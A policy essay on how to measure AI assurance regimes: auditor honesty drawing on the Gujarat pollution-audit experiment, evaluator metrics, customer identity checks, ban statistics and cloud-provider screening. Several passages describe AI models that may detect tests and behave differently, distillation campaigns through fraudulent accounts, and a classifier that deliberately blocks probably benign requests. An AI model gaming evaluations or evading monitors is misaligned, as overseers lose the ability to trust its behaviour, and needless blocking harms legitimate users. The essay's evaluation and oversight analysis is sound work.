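*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that careful companies cannot currently prove they do more than the legal minimum, and that independent certification would let the market reward them. The market can do so only if customers can tell strict certifiers from lenient ones. Otherwise, a strict certificate takes a company more effort to get and earns it nothing extra.

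### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by a firm they hired themselves. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This happened under rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

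The researchers divided 473 plants at random. They left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These second measurements are called back-checks.
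4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, but in the back-checks only 56% were, so at least a third of the passes were wrong.

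The four changes cut false passes by about 80%, from 29% of all readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while 14% of back-checks fell in that range.

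Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimated drop. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

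The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalized plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An assessor who counted only compliant readings would have concluded that the new system had no effect on pollution.

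The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every plant in the new system got that change at the same time. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other, because auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and could still win clients by being known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned to plants.

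Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and made random assignment of auditors compulsory, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* reports that the scheme also included set fees and rechecks. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors.

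### What may not carry over to five developers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but there are only about five frontier developers and a handful of evaluators. Random assignment would soon send each evaluator back to a developer it had already reviewed, and both sides would know it. Researchers also couldn't learn much by comparing two developers under one system with three under another. But a single review may contain dozens of findings, such as "the safeguards block requests for help with making toxins", so researchers could still choose at random which ones to back-check.

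AI evaluators also need more time to learn a client's systems than pollution auditors do. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex settings like financial auditing. They add that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggests this incentive is not enough without oversight.

In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings pointed to false reporting. But two honest AI evaluators can disagree because one had better tools or more time. So a back-checker should first repeat the original procedure to see whether the evaluator reported it truthfully, then try other methods to see whether the procedure missed a danger. Evaluators should lose their licence for false reporting, but a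 missed danger may only mean that everybody needs better tests.

The biggest difference between the Gujarat experiment and AI evaluation may be what a regulator can do after an honest report. Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment. No American agency can yet stop the release of an AI model, so more truthful evaluators might not make developers change anything.

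Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, find that most methods for evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they are usable or effective. They tried their own method on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. The early results were encouraging, but they do not claim to show that better processes cause better outcomes.

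### Boeing and Volkswagen

Two certification failures show what an assessor could have measured before the harm became obvious. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft. Late in the design of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a flight-control program more power to push the nose down, and the program could act on a reading from a single sensor. Key FAA staff did not know how much the program had changed. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA could have redone a random sample of the approvals it had delegated, and counted the safety-critical changes that Boeing made after the original safety assessment without a new review.

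Even an honest tester would have passed Volkswagen's diesel cars, because their software detected the official laboratory test and switched on full pollution controls only then. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen model emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators could have routinely compared road and laboratory emissions for a random sample of cars already on sale. Similarly, when an AI model can detect tests, back-checkers need to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

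### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | Wrong passes ÷ passes that back-checkers re-tested | The rate exceeds a limit set in advance |
| Disagreement | Findings on which two evaluators differ ÷ findings that both made independently | The developer's chosen evaluator is usually the more lenient |
| Adverse findings | Reviews that dispute the developer's view of the risk ÷ all reviews | Developers drop evaluators who criticise them |
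| Access | Working days with the final model, and the share of requests for information that the developer met | Evaluators get a few days and can only send prompts |
| Findings acted on | Serious findings that the developer fixed before release ÷ all serious findings | Developers release models with known flaws |
| Lapsed reviews | Models released because a deadline passed ÷ models due for review | The most capable models lapse most often |

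Suppose licensed evaluators pass several hundred safety findings in a year. A second team re-tests 30 of those passes, chosen at random, and finds that six were wrong. The estimated false-pass rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 39%. If the regulator had set a limit of 10%, this result would be worrying but would not prove that evaluators had exceeded it. Finding 24 wrong passes in 120 would narrow the interval to about 13% to 28%, entirely above the limit. These intervals assume that the findings are independent. If all 30 came from two or three models, the uncertainty would be greater.

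Small samples are also poor for ranking evaluators. If one evaluator has six wrong passes in 30 and another has two in 30, two equally accurate evaluators would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The back-checkers should also re-test some of the evaluators' fails, without knowing which findings were passes and which were fails. This keeps them from simply looking for mistakes in passes and shows whether evaluators wrongly fail safe models.

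When two evaluators disagree, which one is more lenient matters as much as how often they disagree. Suppose a developer's chosen evaluator and an independent one each assess the same 40 questions and differ on ten. If the differences were random, with each evaluator equally likely to be more lenient, the chance that the developer's choice would be more lenient on at least nine of the ten would be about 1%. That result could mean that the developer's evaluator favoured the developer, was less skilled or had poorer access. Access records would help to distinguish these explanations.

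A count of adverse findings is hard to interpret alone, since a high number could mean strict evaluators or dangerous models. An assessor can learn more by checking whether developers rehire evaluators less often after criticism than after praise, which would be direct evidence of evaluator shopping.

Checking evaluators' access requires a record of what they asked for as well as what they received. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without the model's weights or training data. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* argues that evaluators must be able to tell the public what they could not check. Publishing a list of refused requests would give the public this information without revealing any secrets.

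Pass rates can leave out lapsed reviews. If an agency receives 30 models, finishes 24 reviews and passes 22 models, it can report a pass rate of 92%, even though a fifth of the models reached the public without a finished review. OpenAI's plan would allow such releases. Khan suggests giving the agency a time-limited extension instead.

### The designs now on offer

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations", similar to the licensed bodies in the federal FRONTIER Act. Licensing is meant to deter false reports by giving evaluators something valuable to lose, but the risk of losing their certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent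 AI Auditors* (2026), an audit can also help reduce a company's legal liability for harm. This gives the company another reason to want a pass. A licensing agency would need to measure each organisation's false-pass rate and revoke the licences of those with high rates.

Anthropic's proposals are closer to the Gujarat package. They include pooled funding and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment of highly rated evaluators to developers. The ratings would use criteria such as the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning. But a well-argued report can still be wrong, so back-check results would be a better basis.

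AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors who check compliance with state AI laws. Registration becomes mandatory in 2029, although Newsom has ordered his administration to bring some deadlines under the two laws forward by about a year. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign staff who were responsible for the audited matter at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". The register would give assessors a list of auditors to sample, and the old records would let them re-examine a pass if a model later caused harm.

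California does not require developers to have an audit, so a company that expects a bad result can avoid one. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants skipped their audits under Gujarat's old system. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this problem by making outside audits compulsory for large developers. But if developers can choose their auditors, compulsory audits may increase demand for lenient auditors. For audits of this kind, Khan recommends rotating auditors and having them selected independently. Gujarat already rotated auditors, so independent selection is probably more important.

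Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's offices. Anthropic committed to hosting them in September 2026, and on 15 October it announced that six staff from METR had moved in. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to a few categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. Embedded evaluators may find problems that no test of the finished model would reveal, because they can read internal records and question staff.

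Some other evaluators work under less favourable terms. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before. Its first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

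Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff may also come to adopt the staff's views. An assessor could compare embedded evaluators' findings with those of outsiders who test the same model, and check whether the embedded team grows more lenient over time.

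Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, evaluators would learn less if the remaining employees were afraid to speak to them. A confidential survey could measure whether staff feel free to answer evaluators' questions.

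Government-run evaluation removes the developer's power to choose and pay its evaluator. Khan argues that private assessors make sense when a government has too many assessments to do itself, which is hardly the case with about five frontier developers. Government testers could also start sooner than a new industry of certified assessors, and work more easily with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But an agency would have to compete with AI companies' salaries, and would probably hire their former employees, who might return. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period between jobs. She also warns that if developers help to write the agency's test methods, their preferences could carry the authority of a government judgement.

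Private evaluators could do the long reviews while a small government team rechecked a random sample, which would take far fewer people than reviewing every model. Someone outside the government agency would still have to check that team's work, as the New York State Comptroller did with New York City's reviews of hiring-software audits.

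## How to test whether customer checks stop malicious customers

A customer check has to find the few applicants who lie among a large number who don't. The developer rarely learns which approved customers meant harm, or which of the people it refused were honest, so it can't tell from its own records how well the check works. An assessor therefore needs cases where the right answer is known in advance.

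### What to measure at each stage

Customer checks have four stages. The company establishes who the applicant is (identity), decides whether that person may have what they ask for (eligibility), watches what they do with it (monitoring), and acts when it finds abuse (response). The identity check is meant to catch a forged passport. A real hospital technician who sells access to a ransomware gang would pass the identity and eligibility checks, and only monitoring could catch them.

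| Stage | Main measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Wrongful acceptance | Testers with a false identity who get access ÷ all testers with a false identity |
| Eligibility | Wrongful refusal | Qualified applicants whom the company refuses ÷ all qualified applicants |
| Monitoring | Time to detection | Share of abusive accounts that the company detects within 1, 7 and 30 days of the first abuse |
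| Response | Return after a ban | Banned customers who regain access within 90 days ÷ all banned customers |

Both kinds of error can happen at either of the first two stages, so an assessor should calculate both error rates for each stage. The table gives time to detection as shares of cases because an average delay, like the one for late system cards, would leave out cases that are never detected.

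The assessor also has to decide what counts as malicious. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had banned several working scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, but could not say that they intended harm. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that one request concerned a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, which could also lead to better vaccines. An assessor who counts these scientists as malicious gets a higher base rate of malicious customers and fewer wrongful refusals than one who does not. The assessor can sort cases into "broke a stated rule", "showed harmful intent" and "unclear", and publish all three totals so that readers can see how much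 the result depends on this choice.

### When most of the people flagged are honest

Suppose 200,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 200 of them are malicious. The check flags 90% of the malicious applicants and 2% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 3,996 | 195,804 | 199,800 |
| Total | 4,176 | 195,824 | 200,000 |

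Only 4% of the people flagged are malicious, even though the check is right about 98% of the time. If the same 200 malicious applicants were in a pool of just 4,000, the same check would wrongly flag 76 people, and 70% of all the people it flagged would be malicious. So when a company reports what share of its flags were correct, that figure mostly reflects the proportion of its applicants who are malicious.

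The company can have staff review each flagged applicant before refusing anyone. If reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and clear 95% of the wrong ones, wrongful refusals fall from 3,996 to about 200, but the number of malicious customers admitted rises from 20 to 38. At half an hour per case, the review takes about 2,100 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on what a malicious customer could do with the model.

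Re-examining a random sample works well for checking auditors, but it is a poor way to find malicious customers among those approved. If 20 of the 195,824 people admitted were malicious, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them nine times in ten.

Monitoring, bans and repeat applications also affect how many malicious customers have access. Suppose monitoring catches 15 of the 20 admitted customers within a month, and nine of those 15 come back under new names. Then 14 malicious customers still have access, although the company can correctly say that it banned three-quarters of those it had let in. Refused applicants can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who applies ten times has a 65% chance of getting in at least once. If all 200 original applicants were that persistent, about 130 would get in. The 90% detection rate describes single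 applications, so it is a poor guide to how many persistent applicants the check keeps out.

### Test applications and the market for shell companies

A test application avoids the base-rate problem because the tester knows the applicant is fake. The largest experiment of this kind concerned shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Zimmerman explains in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that shell companies can hold bank accounts and own property like any other. Criminals use them because investigators may be unable to trace the real owner. International standards therefore require the firms that set up companies to collect identity documents from their clients.

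For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether company-formation agents ask customers for identification. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries, asking for an untraceable company. Sharman recounts in a 2014 Global Anticorruption Blog post, also titled *Global Shell Games*, that the team wrote under 21 fictitious identities. Some of these supposed clients looked low-risk, while others had the profile of a money launderer, a corrupt official or a terrorist financier. The researchers recorded whether each agent replied and what identification it asked for.

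Findley and colleagues report that 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identification at all. Telling agents about the international rules did not make them more likely to comply.

Company-formation agents in tax havens complied with the rules significantly more often than those in the rich countries of the OECD, and agents in poor countries sometimes did better than those in rich ones, according to AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary for the American Journal of Political Science. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also found lower compliance in OECD countries, using data on 1,639 firms. A likely reason is that richer governments had pressed tax havens for years to tighten their rules while doing less about their own agents. Because countries' reputations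 were a poor guide to compliance, an assessor of AI developers should test the best-known American companies as well as small or foreign ones.

The experiment's responses are also easy to misread. When emails hinted at terrorism or mentioned the US tax authority, agents made fewer offers of anonymous companies, but they also asked for proper documents less often. Both can happen because more agents don't reply. Suppose 100 ordinary emails bring 60 requests for documents, 20 offers without a request for documents and 20 silences, while 100 suspicious emails bring 30, 10 and 60. Suspicious clients receive half as many offers, which is an improvement, but a quarter of the agents who reply ask for nothing in both cases. An assessor should report silence, refusal, a proper check, a partial check and acceptance without a check as separate results.

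Offering to pay extra also reduced compliance. The same offer is worth testing on AI developers and on the resellers who find customers for them, because a sales team may push to get a large account approved when it would never do so for an individual applicant.

The researchers measured what agents asked for by email, so the results don't show whether an agent would have noticed a forged passport. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total to more than 12,000 requests. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compared the results with a worldwide record of rule changes. A regulator could do this for AI by sending the same test applications before and after a new duty takes effect. Researchers have also placed test orders with companies that make custom DNA and found weaknesses in their screening.

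### Running the test on an AI developer

A regulator, or an assessor with the regulator's written authority, could run test applications in five steps.

1. Obtain legal permission and tell one or two senior people at the developer. The staff who review applications must not know.
2. Prepare false applicants of increasing difficulty, from an implausible story with no documents to a registered company with a website and a real employee.
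3. Prepare honest applicants too, including some from small firms and poor countries, to measure wrongful refusals.
4. Assign the stories at random and submit them over several months, so that reviewers don't notice a pattern.
5. Stop as soon as the developer grants access, unless the test covers monitoring as well. In that case, the testers carry out harmless tasks that the developer has agreed in advance should set off an alarm.

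If a developer accepts ten of 100 false applications of similar difficulty, its estimated wrongful-acceptance rate is 10%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 18%. If it stops all 30 in a smaller test, the true rate could still be close to 10%. Testers should report results for easy and difficult applicants separately, because a combined average would look respectable even for a developer that stops every crude fake but admits every front company.

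Even a good test covers only the tricks the testers thought of. Real criminals can spend more money than testers, and they adapt once they learn what works.

### Abuse that both detection channels miss

An assessor can estimate how many abusive accounts remain among real customers from the overlap between accounts found in two independent ways, such as the developer's automated monitoring and tips from companies that have suffered attacks. The same method applies to two teams looking for flaws in a model.

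Suppose the first channel finds 60 abusive accounts, the second finds 40, and 12 accounts appear on both lists. The first channel found 12 of the second's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all abusive accounts, its 60 imply a total of 200. As a formula:

**estimated total = found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both**

Together the two channels found 88 different accounts (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves an estimated 112 that both missed. Because the overlap is only 12 accounts, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 140 to 300.

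All of this assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that an account found by the first is as likely as any other to be found by the second. That is often false, because careless abusers are easy for any channel to find. Suppose there are 40 careless abusers and 400 careful ones. Each channel finds 20 of the careless ones, with 10 in common. The first finds 40 of the careful ones and the second finds 20, with 2 in common. The lists again contain 60 and 40 accounts with an overlap of 12, but the true total is 440, and the two channels together have found only a fifth of it.

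The estimate will instead be too high if one channel looks for cyberattacks and the other for fraud, because few accounts will appear on both lists. An assessor can reduce both errors by making separate estimates for each type of abuse and for large and small accounts, or by adding a third channel. The method also requires that the accounts on each list are abusive and that a customer who appears under two names is counted once.

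Cooperation between companies makes the calculation harder. Anthropic now shares technical signs of abuse with other AI developers and cloud providers. This is sensible, but a partner that finds an account because of Anthropic's warning has not detected it independently. The assessor needs a record of what each company knew before it received the other's information.

### What banks' reports achieved

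Banks have checked customers and reported suspicious transactions for decades, but few of the alerts they review lead to follow-up by the authorities. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that European authorities investigated only about a tenth of the reports they received.

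Low figures of this kind can understate how often investigators use the reports, though critics such as the Cato Institute treat them as evidence that the reports are mostly useless. A bank hears about a follow-up only when an investigator contacts it, and investigators can also search a database of old reports without telling the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72% of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations. Both figures can be right, because most investigators may find the database useful even if they never open most of the reports in it.

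Estimates of the money intercepted are even worse. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that about $1.6 trillion was laundered through the financial system in 2009, and that authorities probably seized or froze about 0.2% of such money. Ronald Pol, a researcher and long-standing critic of the rules, calculated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

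These percentages divide the amount of money seized, which is fairly well recorded, by the amount laundered, which is very uncertain because nobody can count it directly. They also leave out criminals who gave up or had to use slower and more expensive methods because of the rules. But investigators would have found some of the seized money without any report from a bank. The interception rate is therefore good evidence that banks' checks leave nearly all criminal money in criminal hands, but weaker evidence of how much more profitable crime would be without the checks.

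AI developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by numbering every referral to the police or another company and recording whether the recipient opened it, found it useful and acted on it.

### Restricted tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both give selected customers access to cyber capabilities that the public versions of their models refuse to provide, but they choose those customers differently. OpenAI takes applications through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak Access. The programme has two tiers, Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Applicants must supply extra identification and describe their professional use. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to the company's other safeguards.

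Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026) reports that since 1 September 2026 individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which keeps the login secret on a physical device. Those without one get the ordinary level of access. A passkey makes it much harder to steal a member's account by phishing, but it doesn't stop a member who lied on the application or who gives the key to somebody else. Counting stolen accounts would therefore be a fair test of the passkey, but a fall in that number would not show that OpenAI had become better at choosing members.

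Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with a small group of chosen partners. They receive Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. When a company picks its own partners, probably almost none of them are malicious, so false applications would be a poor test of Glasswing's main risk. That risk is misuse by partners' employees or contractors, or by someone with a stolen password. An assessor would learn more by asking how many people at each partner can use the model, how quickly employees lose access after leaving, and whether Anthropic would notice if someone at a partner began examining the software of a company that had not agreed to this.

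For its wider customer base, Anthropic is introducing identity checks in a few situations. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. According to NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data*, the company said the check would let users whose accounts it flags appeal instead of being banned outright. This could reduce wrongful refusals, but users would give up some privacy.

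Applicants get several attempts because many failures come from a blurry photograph or an expired document, so the assessor should count a refusal only after the last attempt. Repeated attempts may also help people cheat. If a forged document had a 20% chance of passing each time, three independent attempts would give it a 49% chance of passing at least once.

The check on organisations relies partly on checks done by others, such as the agents who form companies. A registration number proves that a company exists, but *Global Shell Games* found that some of these agents would form one without asking who owned it. Anthropic also asks for the ID of the person who applies, but that person may be a hired stand-in. Testers should include at least one properly registered company whose real owner stays hidden.

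Neither developer appears to have published a wrongful-acceptance rate from test applications. The only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models in Anthropic's September misuse report was a campaign to copy a model's abilities. This is mildly encouraging, but the report covered the most notable cases Anthropic had found, not a random sample, and the newer models had been available for less time than the older ones.

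### Millions of bans

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The appeal figures for the latest period in this table come from ASI 启示录's (2026) Chinese commentary on Anthropic's report, *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
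|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Nearly eight times as many bans in six months could mean more abuse, better detection, stricter rules or the same people opening more accounts. The categories may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans for breaking its usage policy, while the later reports also mention its terms of service and its list of supported countries.

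The appeals don't show how many of the bans were mistakes. If only the overturned bans were mistakes, there were 42,000 in early 2026. If all banned users had appealed and 11% had won, there would have been about 1.2 million. The higher figure is unlikely because operators of fake accounts probably appeal less often than honest customers. But the lower figure leaves out honest customers who don't appeal and any who lose an appeal they should have won. Independent reviewers could narrow the range by re-examining 1,000 bans chosen at random. If they found 20 mistakes, the estimate would be 228,000 wrongful bans, with a range of about 140,000 to 350,000.

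A ban also achieves little if the customer returns. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The companies reached Claude through services that resell access, and when Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. An assessor should therefore count operators as well as accounts. Anthropic also said people setting up false accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so testers should try those routes first.

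Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*). Alibaba had no comment. The campaign reportedly ran from 22 April to 5 June (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*), which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. Outsiders can't tell from those dates when Anthropic first noticed the campaign, so they can't calculate the time to detection. For this kind of abuse, the number of exchanges before detection matters more than how many days it took.

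Anthropic then reported in September that just over 3,500 fraudulent accounts had made more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Russische Spione und chinesische Konzerne missbrauchen unser Modell* (2026). That is 86% fewer accounts than in the letter's Alibaba figures, but five times as many exchanges. The periods overlap and Anthropic may have counted differently, so this is not a trend, but it shows how a company could report a steep fall in fraudulent accounts while abuse was growing.

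Measuring abuse as a share of revenue would avoid that problem. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) reports a Russian newspaper's reading of the documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. According to the newspaper, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came from users who broke its access rules by reselling Claude or using it in countries where it isn't available. The figure is third-hand, and most of these users may have done nothing dangerous. But if it is roughly right, a large amount of prohibited use gets past the checks for long enough to produce revenue.

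### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, a government order barred foreign nationals from using them, effective immediately. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The order stayed in force for 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

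As a customer check, the shutdown admitted no foreign nationals but refused every American, a wrongful-refusal rate of 100%. Anthropic was already preparing to ask some users for identity documents, but those would not have solved the problem. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that most American driving licences don't show citizenship and that foreigners on a visa can get one. A check can therefore be very good at establishing who someone is without establishing their citizenship, which the rule depends on. Approving whole companies would not have worked either, since an American company may have foreign staff.

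The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models. Agreeing on a short list of known partners was probably easier than sorting a product's hundreds of millions of users by nationality.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary cut off particular categories of customer, so this could happen again. A regulator could prepare by running a drill in which it names a category, such as customers in one country or users without a verified employer, and asks the developer to identify those accounts without suspending them. The assessor would record how long this took and then check a sample of accounts for any wrongly included or left out. A developer that needs two weeks to find the accounts would have to either disobey an urgent order or shut out every customer.

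Anthropic trained a new monitoring classifier before Fable 5 returned. By the company's account, it blocks the technique behind the government's concern more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, so that someone who gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach anything dangerous. When a request is blocked, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a mistaken block harms an honest customer less than a ban would. An assessor should record these blocks separately from refused applications, since a customer who passes every identity check may still be unable to do legitimate work.

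Anthropic also requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. If investigators first suspect a slow campaign on day 60, they may no longer have the early requests. Testers could spread one harmless but suspicious pattern of requests over a few hours and another over two months, and compare how often the developer notices each.

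### Checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers could stop some customers whom developers never see, such as a group that rents chips to run an open-weight model. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also describes monitoring duties and a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary of Commerce.

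The Commerce Department's 2024 rule on customer checks by cloud companies was still a proposal in March 2025, when AGORA, a database of AI laws, recorded its text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the rule's AI reporting duties, but the 2021 order behind its identity checks remained. The interim rule of November 2026 is narrower and covers chips in overseas data centres. An assessor therefore cannot treat the 2024 proposal as a duty that cloud companies have followed or broken.

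Some companies check their customers anyway, and testers can measure how well. The difficult cases are customers who act for someone else or divide their work. A group that spreads a large training run over ten accounts at several providers may look like ten medium-sized customers. To test for this, a regulator could set up several small companies with the same hidden owner, have each rent computing power through a different reseller, and see whether any provider connects them. The rentals can be small because the test is about detecting shared ownership.

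Staging a large training run to test whether providers notice it would be far too expensive, but developers who have already done such runs could let assessors use the records. Assessors would give providers' staff these usage logs without names, mixed with logs from customers who did other heavy computing, such as weather forecasting or film rendering, and ask them to pick out the AI training. If the staff found 18 of 20 training runs and wrongly picked 10 of 200 other jobs, their detection rate would be 90% and their false-alarm rate 5%. Large training runs are much rarer among real customers than the one job in eleven in this test, so most alarms could be false even at these rates.

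## How to measure what escapes to models and suppliers outside the regime

To measure what a refusal achieved, an assessor needs to know how much help blocked attackers can get elsewhere, how many of them get it, and how long they have to wait.

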